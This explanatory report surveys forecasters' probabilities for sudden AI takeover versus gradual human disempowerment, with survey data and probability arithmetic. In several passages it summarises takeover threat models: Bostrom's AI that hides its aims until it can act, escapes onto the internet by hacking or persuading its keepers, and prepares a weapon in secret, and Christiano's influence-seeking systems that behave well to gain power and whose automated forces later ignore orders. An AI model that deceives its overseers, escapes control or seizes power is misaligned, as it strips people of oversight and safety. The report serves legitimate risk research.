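# How much probability forecasters give to gradual and to sudden AI catastrophe

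## Two routes to catastrophe and three ways to count it

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within those ten years.

Either number could be called Christiano's p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has settled which outcomes the term covers. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The two men may be estimating different outcomes, although a gap that wide presumably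 reflects real disagreement too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Researchers survey panels to get a steadier estimate than one person's intuition. Some panels consist of AI specialists and others of superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. That record is only weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away. A panel's estimate is still ambiguous if it is a single percentage, because it combines how people might lose control of their future with what would happen to them afterwards. Forecasters can agree about one and disagree about the other.

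### A seizure of power and a slow loss of influence

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize decisive power against the will of the people in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts in a laboratory with a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. At first, the programmers do most of the work. Then the program becomes better at AI design than they are, each improvement speeds up the next, and its abilities soon far exceed theirs. Suppose its goal is to please its sponsor, and it discovers that the surest way is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it has a reason to hide the idea and behave well until nobody can resist. Bostrom calls the switch to open action a treacherous turn. In his scenario, the AI gets onto the internet by hacking or by persuading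 its keepers, recruits human helpers, secretly prepares a weapon, and then attacks.

The AI in this story could kill people without hating them. Bostrom argues that almost any goal, even computing the digits of pi, gives a powerful system a reason to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both a possible threat and a source of useful atoms. In one variant, people can no longer interfere, so the AI doesn't attack them, but they die when it covers the Earth's surface with solar panels and reactors.

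*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, condenses the sequence into four phases: pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. It also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

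In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that things will probably not go wrong through a powerful, malicious AI catching its creators by surprise. He told a story in two parts, the first of which involves no coup. That part is about the gap between goals that people can measure and goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred ways of persuading him and keep whichever works, but trial and error doesn't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes persuading Bob much easier and does much less to help him decide.

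Christiano then describes how this could play out in the institutions people rely on, a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". Police forces use AI to reduce complaints, and end up suppressing them and hiding failures. Companies use it to raise profits, and end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money affects the world. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures, but eventually this becomes too hard for human reasoning and people hand it over to AI as well. Countries that try to slow this down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people do get richer for a time, so educated observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone accepts that something is.

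*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the slow route its usual name. It describes human influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinking step by step as AI replaces people, with no single seizure of power. Its explanation depends more on what institutions need than on what people measure. People influence economies and states openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

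If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that don't. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies replacing them can spend their growing profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures would reinforce one another until nobody could reverse the result.

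The two gradual stories differ on how much solving alignment would help, which matters a good deal for the probabilities. Christiano described what happens if people fail at intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In his version, solving that one technical problem would lower the risk of both routes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough, because people could do that, escape a takeover, and still lose their influence.

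### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) divides such outcomes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Following both philosophers, this report uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive it.

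Forecasters often use narrower definitions than this. The narrowest, extinction-only counting, treats a future as a catastrophe only if no humans remain. It is the easiest definition to apply, but it handles some cases oddly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, point out that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Bostrom's wording also concerns intelligent life from Earth, not humans, so an AI that killed everyone might itself be the surviving intelligent life. The killing would then qualify only under the second half of his definition.

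The philosopher Hilary Greaves works through that problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). The best extinction-based definition she can find is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. The definition includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does. She argues that, on an impartial view, replacement by beings who share those two properties need not be a catastrophe. Ord also leaves room for this. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of our successors. Forecasters who count only extinction avoid the issue by asking only about humans.

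Greaves mainly objects that extinction leaves out cases that analysts worry about at least as much. A war or pandemic could reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, leaving most future people in very poor conditions.

Collapse-based counting includes some of these futures. It covers extinction, mass death and the breakdown of civilisation, with a threshold that varies from study to study. Christiano's 20% is for the death of "most humans", by which he meant more than half. A study that set the threshold at a tenth of the population would count a much wider set of events, some of which humanity could recover from. Those recoverable disasters are not existential catastrophes. Ord requires that a collapse be unrecoverable, and *Existential catastrophe*, an entry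 on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires among other things that it be global. Collapse-based counting can therefore include events that the broad definition excludes.

Potential-based counting includes any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved, even if many people survive. For AI, the most important case is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it. They note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout.

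It is debatable whether the total should include a prosperous version, which doesn't look much like Ord's dystopia. Kulveit and colleagues would include it. They argue that even if living standards never fell, people would have lost an enormous amount of potential because they could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. A forecaster who thought that people well looked after under AI rule had a decent future could predict the same events as someone who agreed with Kulveit and colleagues, but report a much lower probability. Potential-based estimates therefore contain a value judgement as well as a forecast.

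They also depend on permanence, which is hard to observe, whereas people can count deaths by a fixed date. Greaves imagines someone assessing an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover just after it has happened. The regime looks likely to last for ever, but the assessor cannot be certain that it won't fall in fifty years.

### Speed and end state are separate questions

Whether an AI takeover is sudden or gradual is a poor guide to whether it kills everyone. In the second part of his 2019 essay, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. A shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, then sets off a cascade of failures in automated systems. The destruction is large and visible, and people never regain control. But he also allows for "bloodless revolutions", in which military leaders issue an order, find that the automated forces ignore it,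 and discover that every means of responding has the same problem.

The slow route also has several possible ends. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. They think AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that this could plausibly end in extinction. According to Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another end, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other lesser harms accumulate until society breaks down irreversibly.

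| End state | After a sudden takeover | After gradual disempowerment | Which methods count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans remain | An AI strikes with a weapon it prepared in secret (Bostrom) | People can no longer obtain what they need to live (Kulveit and colleagues) | All three |
| Mass death or collapse, with survivors | Automated systems fail in a cascade and people never regain control (Christiano) | Accumulated harms break society down (Kasirzadeh) | Collapse-based, if it passes the study's threshold; potential-based, if the loss is permanent and drastic |
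| Most people alive, control gone for good | Automated forces stop obeying orders, without bloodshed (Christiano) | People stay wealthy but no longer direct the economy (Kulveit and colleagues) | Potential-based only, if the loss is drastic |

Changing the definition removes rows from this table, not columns. For an extinction-only count to remove exactly the gradual part of someone's estimate, that person would have to expect every takeover to kill everyone and every slow decline to leave survivors. Christiano, for example, sees a good chance that AI systems take over without killing everyone.

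### The arithmetic

The share removed is the fraction of a person's total estimated risk that stops counting when a narrower definition replaces a broader one:

share removed = 1 − (risk still counted ÷ total risk)

A hypothetical forecaster gives 30% to existential catastrophe of any kind, including 12 percentage points for extinction and 6 for permanent collapse with survivors. Counting only extinction keeps 12 of the 30 points and removes 60% of the total. Counting collapse as well keeps 18 points and removes 40%. Counting only extinction would also remove 60% for a forecaster with a total of 3% and 1.2 points for extinction, because the share removed depends on the mix of outcomes and not on the total probability.

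The formula works only if the narrower risk falls entirely within the broader one. If a study's definition of collapse includes disasters from which humanity recovers, a person's figure for collapse could exceed their figure for existential catastrophe, and the share removed would be negative.

Splitting the risk by route takes conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another has or hasn't happened. If a takeover would come first and cut the slow process short, then:

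P(gradual) = P(no takeover) × P(gradual, given no takeover)

In another invented example, AI systems seize power in 40 of 100 equally likely futures. In 15 of the other 60, humans gradually and permanently lose their influence. The conditional probability of gradual disempowerment, given no takeover, is therefore 25%, and the plain probability is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. The total risk from both routes is 55%. Adding the 25% directly to the 40% would give 65%, which is too high because the 25% applies only to the 60 futures without a takeover.

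A forecaster can give gradual disempowerment a low probability because they think takeover is likely, even if they aren't optimistic about the slow route. For example, a forecaster who gives takeover a 90% chance has only 10 percentage points left for all other outcomes. If they think humanity would have a 50% chance of slowly losing its influence in a world that escaped takeover, their plain probability for the gradual route is 5%.

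The formula also needs a rule for mixed cases. In Christiano's essay, a slow loss of control can lead to a sudden one, as society comes to depend on systems that later stop cooperating. Here, such a future counts as a takeover, and P(gradual) covers only futures in which humans gradually lose influence and AI never seizes power.

Surveys add a further complication, because they usually report medians. The median is the middle answer once the answers are in order, and the medians for several outcomes need not add up to 100% even when every respondent's own answers do. Three invented forecasters show how this happens:

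| | Extinction | Permanent loss, with survivors | No catastrophe | Share removed by extinction-only counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 86% |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 10% | 70% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 30% | 33% |

Each forecaster's three probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 70%. The median in each column can come from a different person, and the size of the high answers (70%, 60% and 70%) doesn't affect it. Averages would add up to 100%, but one extreme answer can change an average a lot.

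The same effect distorts the share of risk removed by counting only extinction. In this group, the median total risk is 70% and the median extinction risk is 20%, which implies that 71% of the risk is removed. But when the share is calculated for each person, the median is 33%. The person-by-person figure is better when a study publishes individual answers. If it publishes only medians, their ratio is a rough substitute that can be off by as much as it is here.

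## Surveys that ask AI safety specialists which catastrophe they expect

To split a person's p(doom) by type of catastrophe, researchers can ask them to suppose that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and then say what kind it was. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) put that question to AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. Of the 135 people invited, who included staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, 75 replied.

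Respondents answered the survey more than two years before ChatGPT came out and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment. But no later survey of specialists seems to have divided the risk as finely, so it is still the starting point for learning how specialists weigh gradual and sudden catastrophe.

### The 2020 scenarios and results

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey listed the five scenarios that earlier writers had discussed most, plus a catch-all option for any others. One of the five came from Bostrom's book and two from Christiano's 2019 essay.

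| Scenario | What respondents read | Mean share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what people value | 16% |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* (influence-seeking AI) | Training accidentally produces multiple AIs that seek influence. They later fail catastrophically, and humans die out "or otherwise permanently lose all influence over the future" | 16% |
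| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* (measurable goals) | AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future", and neither scenario above occurs | 18% |
| War | Developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | 15–18% |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind | 15–18% |
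| Other | Anything else | 25% |

Only the measurable-goals scenario describes slow erosion. "Superintelligence" describes a sudden takeover. The influence-seeking AI scenario also counts as a takeover because it ends with AI systems in control against people's will, though they may spread through society for years first. War and misuse fit neither category because humans do the damage.

All of these figures are shares of a total risk whose size the question did not specify. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 80% could both give 18% to measurable goals. The means also add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because Clarke and colleagues told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean comes from a slightly different group.

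The medians were lower, at between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". They add up to between 70% and 82.5% rather than 100%, for the reason shown earlier with the three invented forecasters. Adding medians can therefore mislead. The separate medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI ("Superintelligence" and Christiano's two) add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' totals for those three was 50%.

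On average, these specialists gave slow erosion about as much probability as either of the takeover scenarios, and a bit more than half as much as the two combined. Few of them would have given that split individually. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ranged from 5% to 20%.

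To put this disagreement in context, Clarke and colleagues calculated that if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual averages were between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, so respondents differed a great deal but did not divide into groups that were each certain of one option. They also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die).

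Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues noted that these respondents might have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, while finding a fast takeover just as plausible as before if nothing pre-empted it. Almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which gave respondents many new candidates for what might happen first.

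### How far the 2020 categories hold up

The 18% for measurable goals is the survey's nearest figure to an estimate for gradual disempowerment, but it could be too high or too low.

The figure could be too low because the description covers only one mechanism, AI systems that pursue the wrong targets. Kulveit and colleagues later described a kind of decline that could happen even with aligned systems. A respondent who already had that in mind had no obvious option except "other".

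This estimate could be too high. Respondents read that people would permanently lose *some* influence in this scenario and *all* influence under influence-seeking AI, so they may have counted mild outcomes as part of this scenario. The instruction to assume an existential catastrophe should have ruled those out, but only if respondents kept it in mind while reading each description.

The biggest problem is the "Other" category, which had the highest median and mean. Some respondents explained in comments what they meant by it, but most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up. At least a few were explicitly variations on "Superintelligence" or on Christiano's two stories, so some of the 25% given to "Other" belongs to the sudden and gradual routes. The published results don't show how much belongs to each.

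The named scenarios also overlap, since a slow loss of control can lead to a sudden one. Clarke and colleagues therefore counted a future as slow erosion only if neither takeover scenario also occurred. This rule is sensible, but it requires respondents to imagine the whole course of a future before classifying it. When a reader tried in 2023 to use the shares to rank fields of safety work, Clarke advised against it, partly because of the overlap and because respondents had been so unsure.

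Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe had occurred which humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition explicitly included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. This potential-based definition is very broad. One reader pointed out that it technically covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if one had been built. The designers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. One respondent recalled, in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected to combining the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little.

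The survey roughly divides the risk by how the catastrophe comes about, but the answers can't show how much of the risk is extinction, because the definition is so broad and respondents weren't asked how many people would survive each scenario. The description of influence-seeking AI even puts extinction and permanent disempowerment in the same sentence.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the full paper, which was not public at the time. According to the post, respondents also estimated the total risk, with a median of about 10% and individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. The median was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. The 10% is for existential catastrophe, which can leave billions of people alive, and going by the shares respondents gave to different causes, a good part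 of it would come from war or misuse. But the post concludes that even people who work on aligning AI mostly give about 10% to "human extinction" from unaligned AI, which is a much narrower claim.

According to the post, respondents worried slightly more about the risks they work on. Those in government and policy work gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Judging from the graphs, the post puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%.

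### Two surveys that asked for a total

In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance specialists, as opposed to AI researchers in general. One was the 2020 scenario survey. The other, from 2021, went to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it could have been, because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30%.

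The survey defined catastrophe by lost potential and did not split the risk by route. Respondents' comments show that their answers depended heavily on how they read the wording. One found "drastically less" confusing because it might describe either a wonderful future that could have been better still or the destruction of the world, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another answered 50% but thought the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. That respondent's estimate could therefore fall by more than two thirds without any change in what they expected to happen.

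A newer survey has the same difficulty, more severely. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean well above the median.

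That question combined human extinction and permanent disempowerment, but an extinction-only count would include only the first. Some attendees separated the two in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad or worthless. Whether a potential-based count should include that person's disempowerment risk depends on how valuable such a future would be, which attendees weren't asked to judge.

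Others used the comments to question or change the definition of disempowerment. One attendee didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if "humans as they exist today aren't around". It isn't clear whether this attendee would still have counted such a future as extinction. A second attendee counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded cases in which people deliberately empower a successor species that shares many of those values. Someone else asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

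Attendees also disagreed about whether one outcome tends to lead to the other. One thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, while another thought it quite likely once people cede control to AI, whatever alignment methods they use. The first based most of their probability on the knock-on effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk, though most attendees presumably had AI in mind. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

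The newer figure and the 10% median from 2020 come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show a rise. Even the 2020 and 2021 surveys, which went to similar organisations less than a year apart, produced medians of 10% and 30%. Changes in wording and in who replied can evidently shift the median as much as six years of AI progress might.

The Summit organisers also asked where the field should put more or less of its resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on "AI-enabled human takeover" scored highest, at +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more or much more of it. Work on making good futures better scored +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less.

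Attendees were judging where additional effort should go, so the low score for misaligned AI doesn't mean they thought it unlikely. A large risk that already gets most of the attention can deserve less additional effort than a smaller one that gets hardly any. The average also hides a split by timeline. Attendees who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, but those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. "AI-enabled human takeover" means that a person or group uses AI to seize power and set up, for example, a permanent authoritarian state. It differs from gradual disempowerment because some humans would still be in charge.

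### Who gets asked

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to how the organisers presented the Summit results. He thought the attendees were "heavily selected for belief alignment" with a cluster of people he associated with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. In his account, the organisers invited people partly because they fitted that cluster, gave them memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and then reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. Several widely read memos on the organisers' reading list had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. He guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

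The organiser who replied agreed that the description of the group was fair for an event about existential risk, and that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But he thought Kulveit overstated how much this influenced the answers. Soon after the launch, the organisers had begun ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI did well. He thought many attendees had probably considered the questions beforehand, and many had probably filled in the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data on the timing.

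The memo effect applies mostly to the resource question. A memo about dictatorship might well make someone want more work on dictatorship, but there is less reason to think it would change their estimate of extinction or disempowerment by 2100. The guest list could affect the answers to both questions. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people who see safety as a social and political problem involving many AI systems. This commenter placed Kulveit in the last group. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

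Surveys at such events might understate how seriously the wider field takes gradual disempowerment if few of the people who developed the idea attend. It's hard to be confident about this, because nobody has published estimates for the gradual route broken down by group. There is better evidence that estimates of the total risk depend on who takes part. In the 2021 survey, respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates than everyone else, so adding or removing a few of them would change the result.

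A more basic selection effect applies to every survey in this section. People who think AI poses little danger seldom work on AI safety and are rarely invited to a summit on existential security. One commenter on the Summit results noted that someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has less reason to become an AI safety leader, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other events. Both effects push the reported total probability up compared with the views of AI experts in general, but they don't obviously favour one route over the other.

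Conversely, some respondents may have understated their probabilities for fear of making the field look weird. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy for this reason about giving high probabilities in a survey of this kind in August 2020, but reported their real numbers anyway.

### What specialists describe without a list

Unlike the 2020 survey, interviews let people describe the catastrophe they expect without fitting it into someone else's categories. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. Most interviewees understood "existential catastrophe" in Ord's sense, so their answers could include futures in which nobody dies.

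Takeover by misaligned AI was still the most common story. Seven of the 17 people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight can't be counted on either side, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. McLean also picked people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the share who accepted the story isn't an estimate of how common the view is.

Several of the alternatives were slow. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy with hardly any human input, in a way roughly compatible with human life. At some point it stops making sense for people to be in charge, and they end up in something like a wildlife preserve. "We get Australia", he said, and people wouldn't be allowed to interfere with anything beyond it. A great many people would survive but be permanently disempowered, so this would count as a catastrophe only under a definition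 based on humanity's lost potential.

Gillian Hadfield described a collapse in which society deploys AI widely in banking, law and other institutions, but the systems can't reliably follow social and legal rules. People lose trust in the institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and eventually withdraw from the economy and grow their own food at home. She thought this would be hard to reverse because nobody knows how to rebuild trust. Her scenario might count as a catastrophe under a definition that includes collapse, depending on the threshold, but not under one limited to extinction.

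Nora Belrose put AI takeover at around 1% and a permanent concentration of wealth and power at around 5%. Her reasoning overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' argument about labour: most people can sell their work today, which limits how poor they can become, and AI might remove that limit. But in her scenario an elite keeps control of the AI, so whether it counts as gradual disempowerment depends on whether "humans" means humanity as a whole or any humans at all.

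Alex Turner, who rejected the usual takeover story, argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, rather than twisting every request. He thought an AI takeover was possible, but that it would happen because a human had asked for it. He expected a complicated mix of job losses, shifts in wealth, and a gradual loss of human control and autonomy. He was one of four interviewees who leaned especially strongly towards the view that no simple story would describe what happens.

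David Krueger's answers show how hard it can be to sort people into a sudden camp and a gradual one. He traced the danger to humanity's inability to coordinate, which he compared to decades of inadequate action on climate change. That sounds like a gradual catastrophe, and he later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. But he expected the process to end in something close to the conventional picture of an out-of-control superintelligence. He also found it highly plausible that the world could go in less than a month from a more or less preserved status quo to superhuman AI systems running amok.

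The interviews have the same selection problems as the surveys, and an additional one. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, even though many interviewees criticised MIRI's views. The interviewees gave their opinions in 2023 and early 2024, and may have changed them since. The interviews do show that some specialists had slow catastrophes in mind before the term "gradual disempowerment" was widely used, and brought them up without a list to choose from.

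### Gradual disempowerment by name

No survey of specialists from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked for the probability of gradual disempowerment by name, although the term has reached mainstream news. It was the subject of CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* in October 2026.

The closest recent study covers a broader group of experts and a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts run in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons, and could revise their answers in later rounds. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, rated the severity only of those they knew well, and estimated the chance that each would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030.

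One of the five risks the experts rated most severe was "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of those who own or have access to it. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They expected the same efforts to reduce the risk from competition between AI developers by more, from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most "stubbornly persistent" risk, arguing that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

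These percentages can't replace the missing estimate. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and humanity could recover from either. Their criteria for less tangible harm include "authoritarian lock-in", which is closer to a permanent loss of potential, but the published figure combines it with all the other harms. Power centralisation also mainly concerns some people gaining power over others, as in Belrose's scenario, rather than people losing it to AI. Finally, the question covered only the years up to 2030, so an expert who was sure that humans would lose control of their future over the following thirty years could have answered with a number close to zero.

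## Surveys of AI researchers that combine extinction and disempowerment

The most quoted estimate of AI risk comes from people who publish AI research, few of whom specialise in safety. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. Lead researcher Katja Grace wrote in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon", but they don't appear to have come out. The latest published answers date from October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI.

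Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported those answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied.

### Three wordings and their results

All three versions of the main question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

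| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents who saw the loss-of-control wording gave higher probabilities than those who saw the broader question. Yet losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered each version, but the samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey produced the same reversal. The wording itself probably raised the estimates, perhaps because it gave people a particular story to imagine. It also doesn't separate sudden from gradual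 catastrophe, because humans could lose control of AI in a coup or over decades of growing dependence.

Comparing answers with and without the time limit also doesn't show whether respondents expected a gradual or a sudden catastrophe. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with the limit, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it suggests that respondents expected most of the risk to fall within a century, which is long enough for either kind of catastrophe.

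Small differences between the answers to different wordings deserve little weight, because wording greatly affected other answers in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will eventually outperform people at every task and divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. They gave the worst kind, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Grace and colleagues thought the similar medians might mean that people who predicted extremely bad outcomes mostly had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind.

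That inference is weak, because people like round numbers and 5% could easily be the median answer to two different questions. The means were further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. Between 2022 and 2023 the first mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the second hardly changed. The published averages fit two explanations for the gap. Some respondents may have regarded permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", the next category up, or dividing 100% among five categories may have left less for the worst one.

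### Why nobody can split the 5%

A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction and almost no chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. That person's estimate for extinction alone could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 5%.

In the FAQ, Grace explains that AI Impacts deliberately chose the broader wording to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people are still alive. She lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations. She also sees some anecdotal evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

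The figure isn't a full potential-based estimate either. The word "similarly" limits disempowerment to cases as permanent and severe as extinction, so respondents might have left out a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule. The question also doesn't mention a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent dictatorship run by humans, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether those counted as disempowerment.

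Grace and colleagues asked about the speed of technological progress, not the speed of a catastrophe. The median respondent gave about an even chance that the following argument was broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Other respondents estimated how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions after they could outperform people at every task. The median estimates were 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty.

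The 10% suggests that the typical respondent doubted the sudden leap in ability in Bostrom's story. It is much weaker evidence about how a catastrophe would unfold. Even very fast progress could lead to a slow loss of influence if institutions took decades to hand over their decisions, and a coup could still happen after slow progress.

### From "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction"

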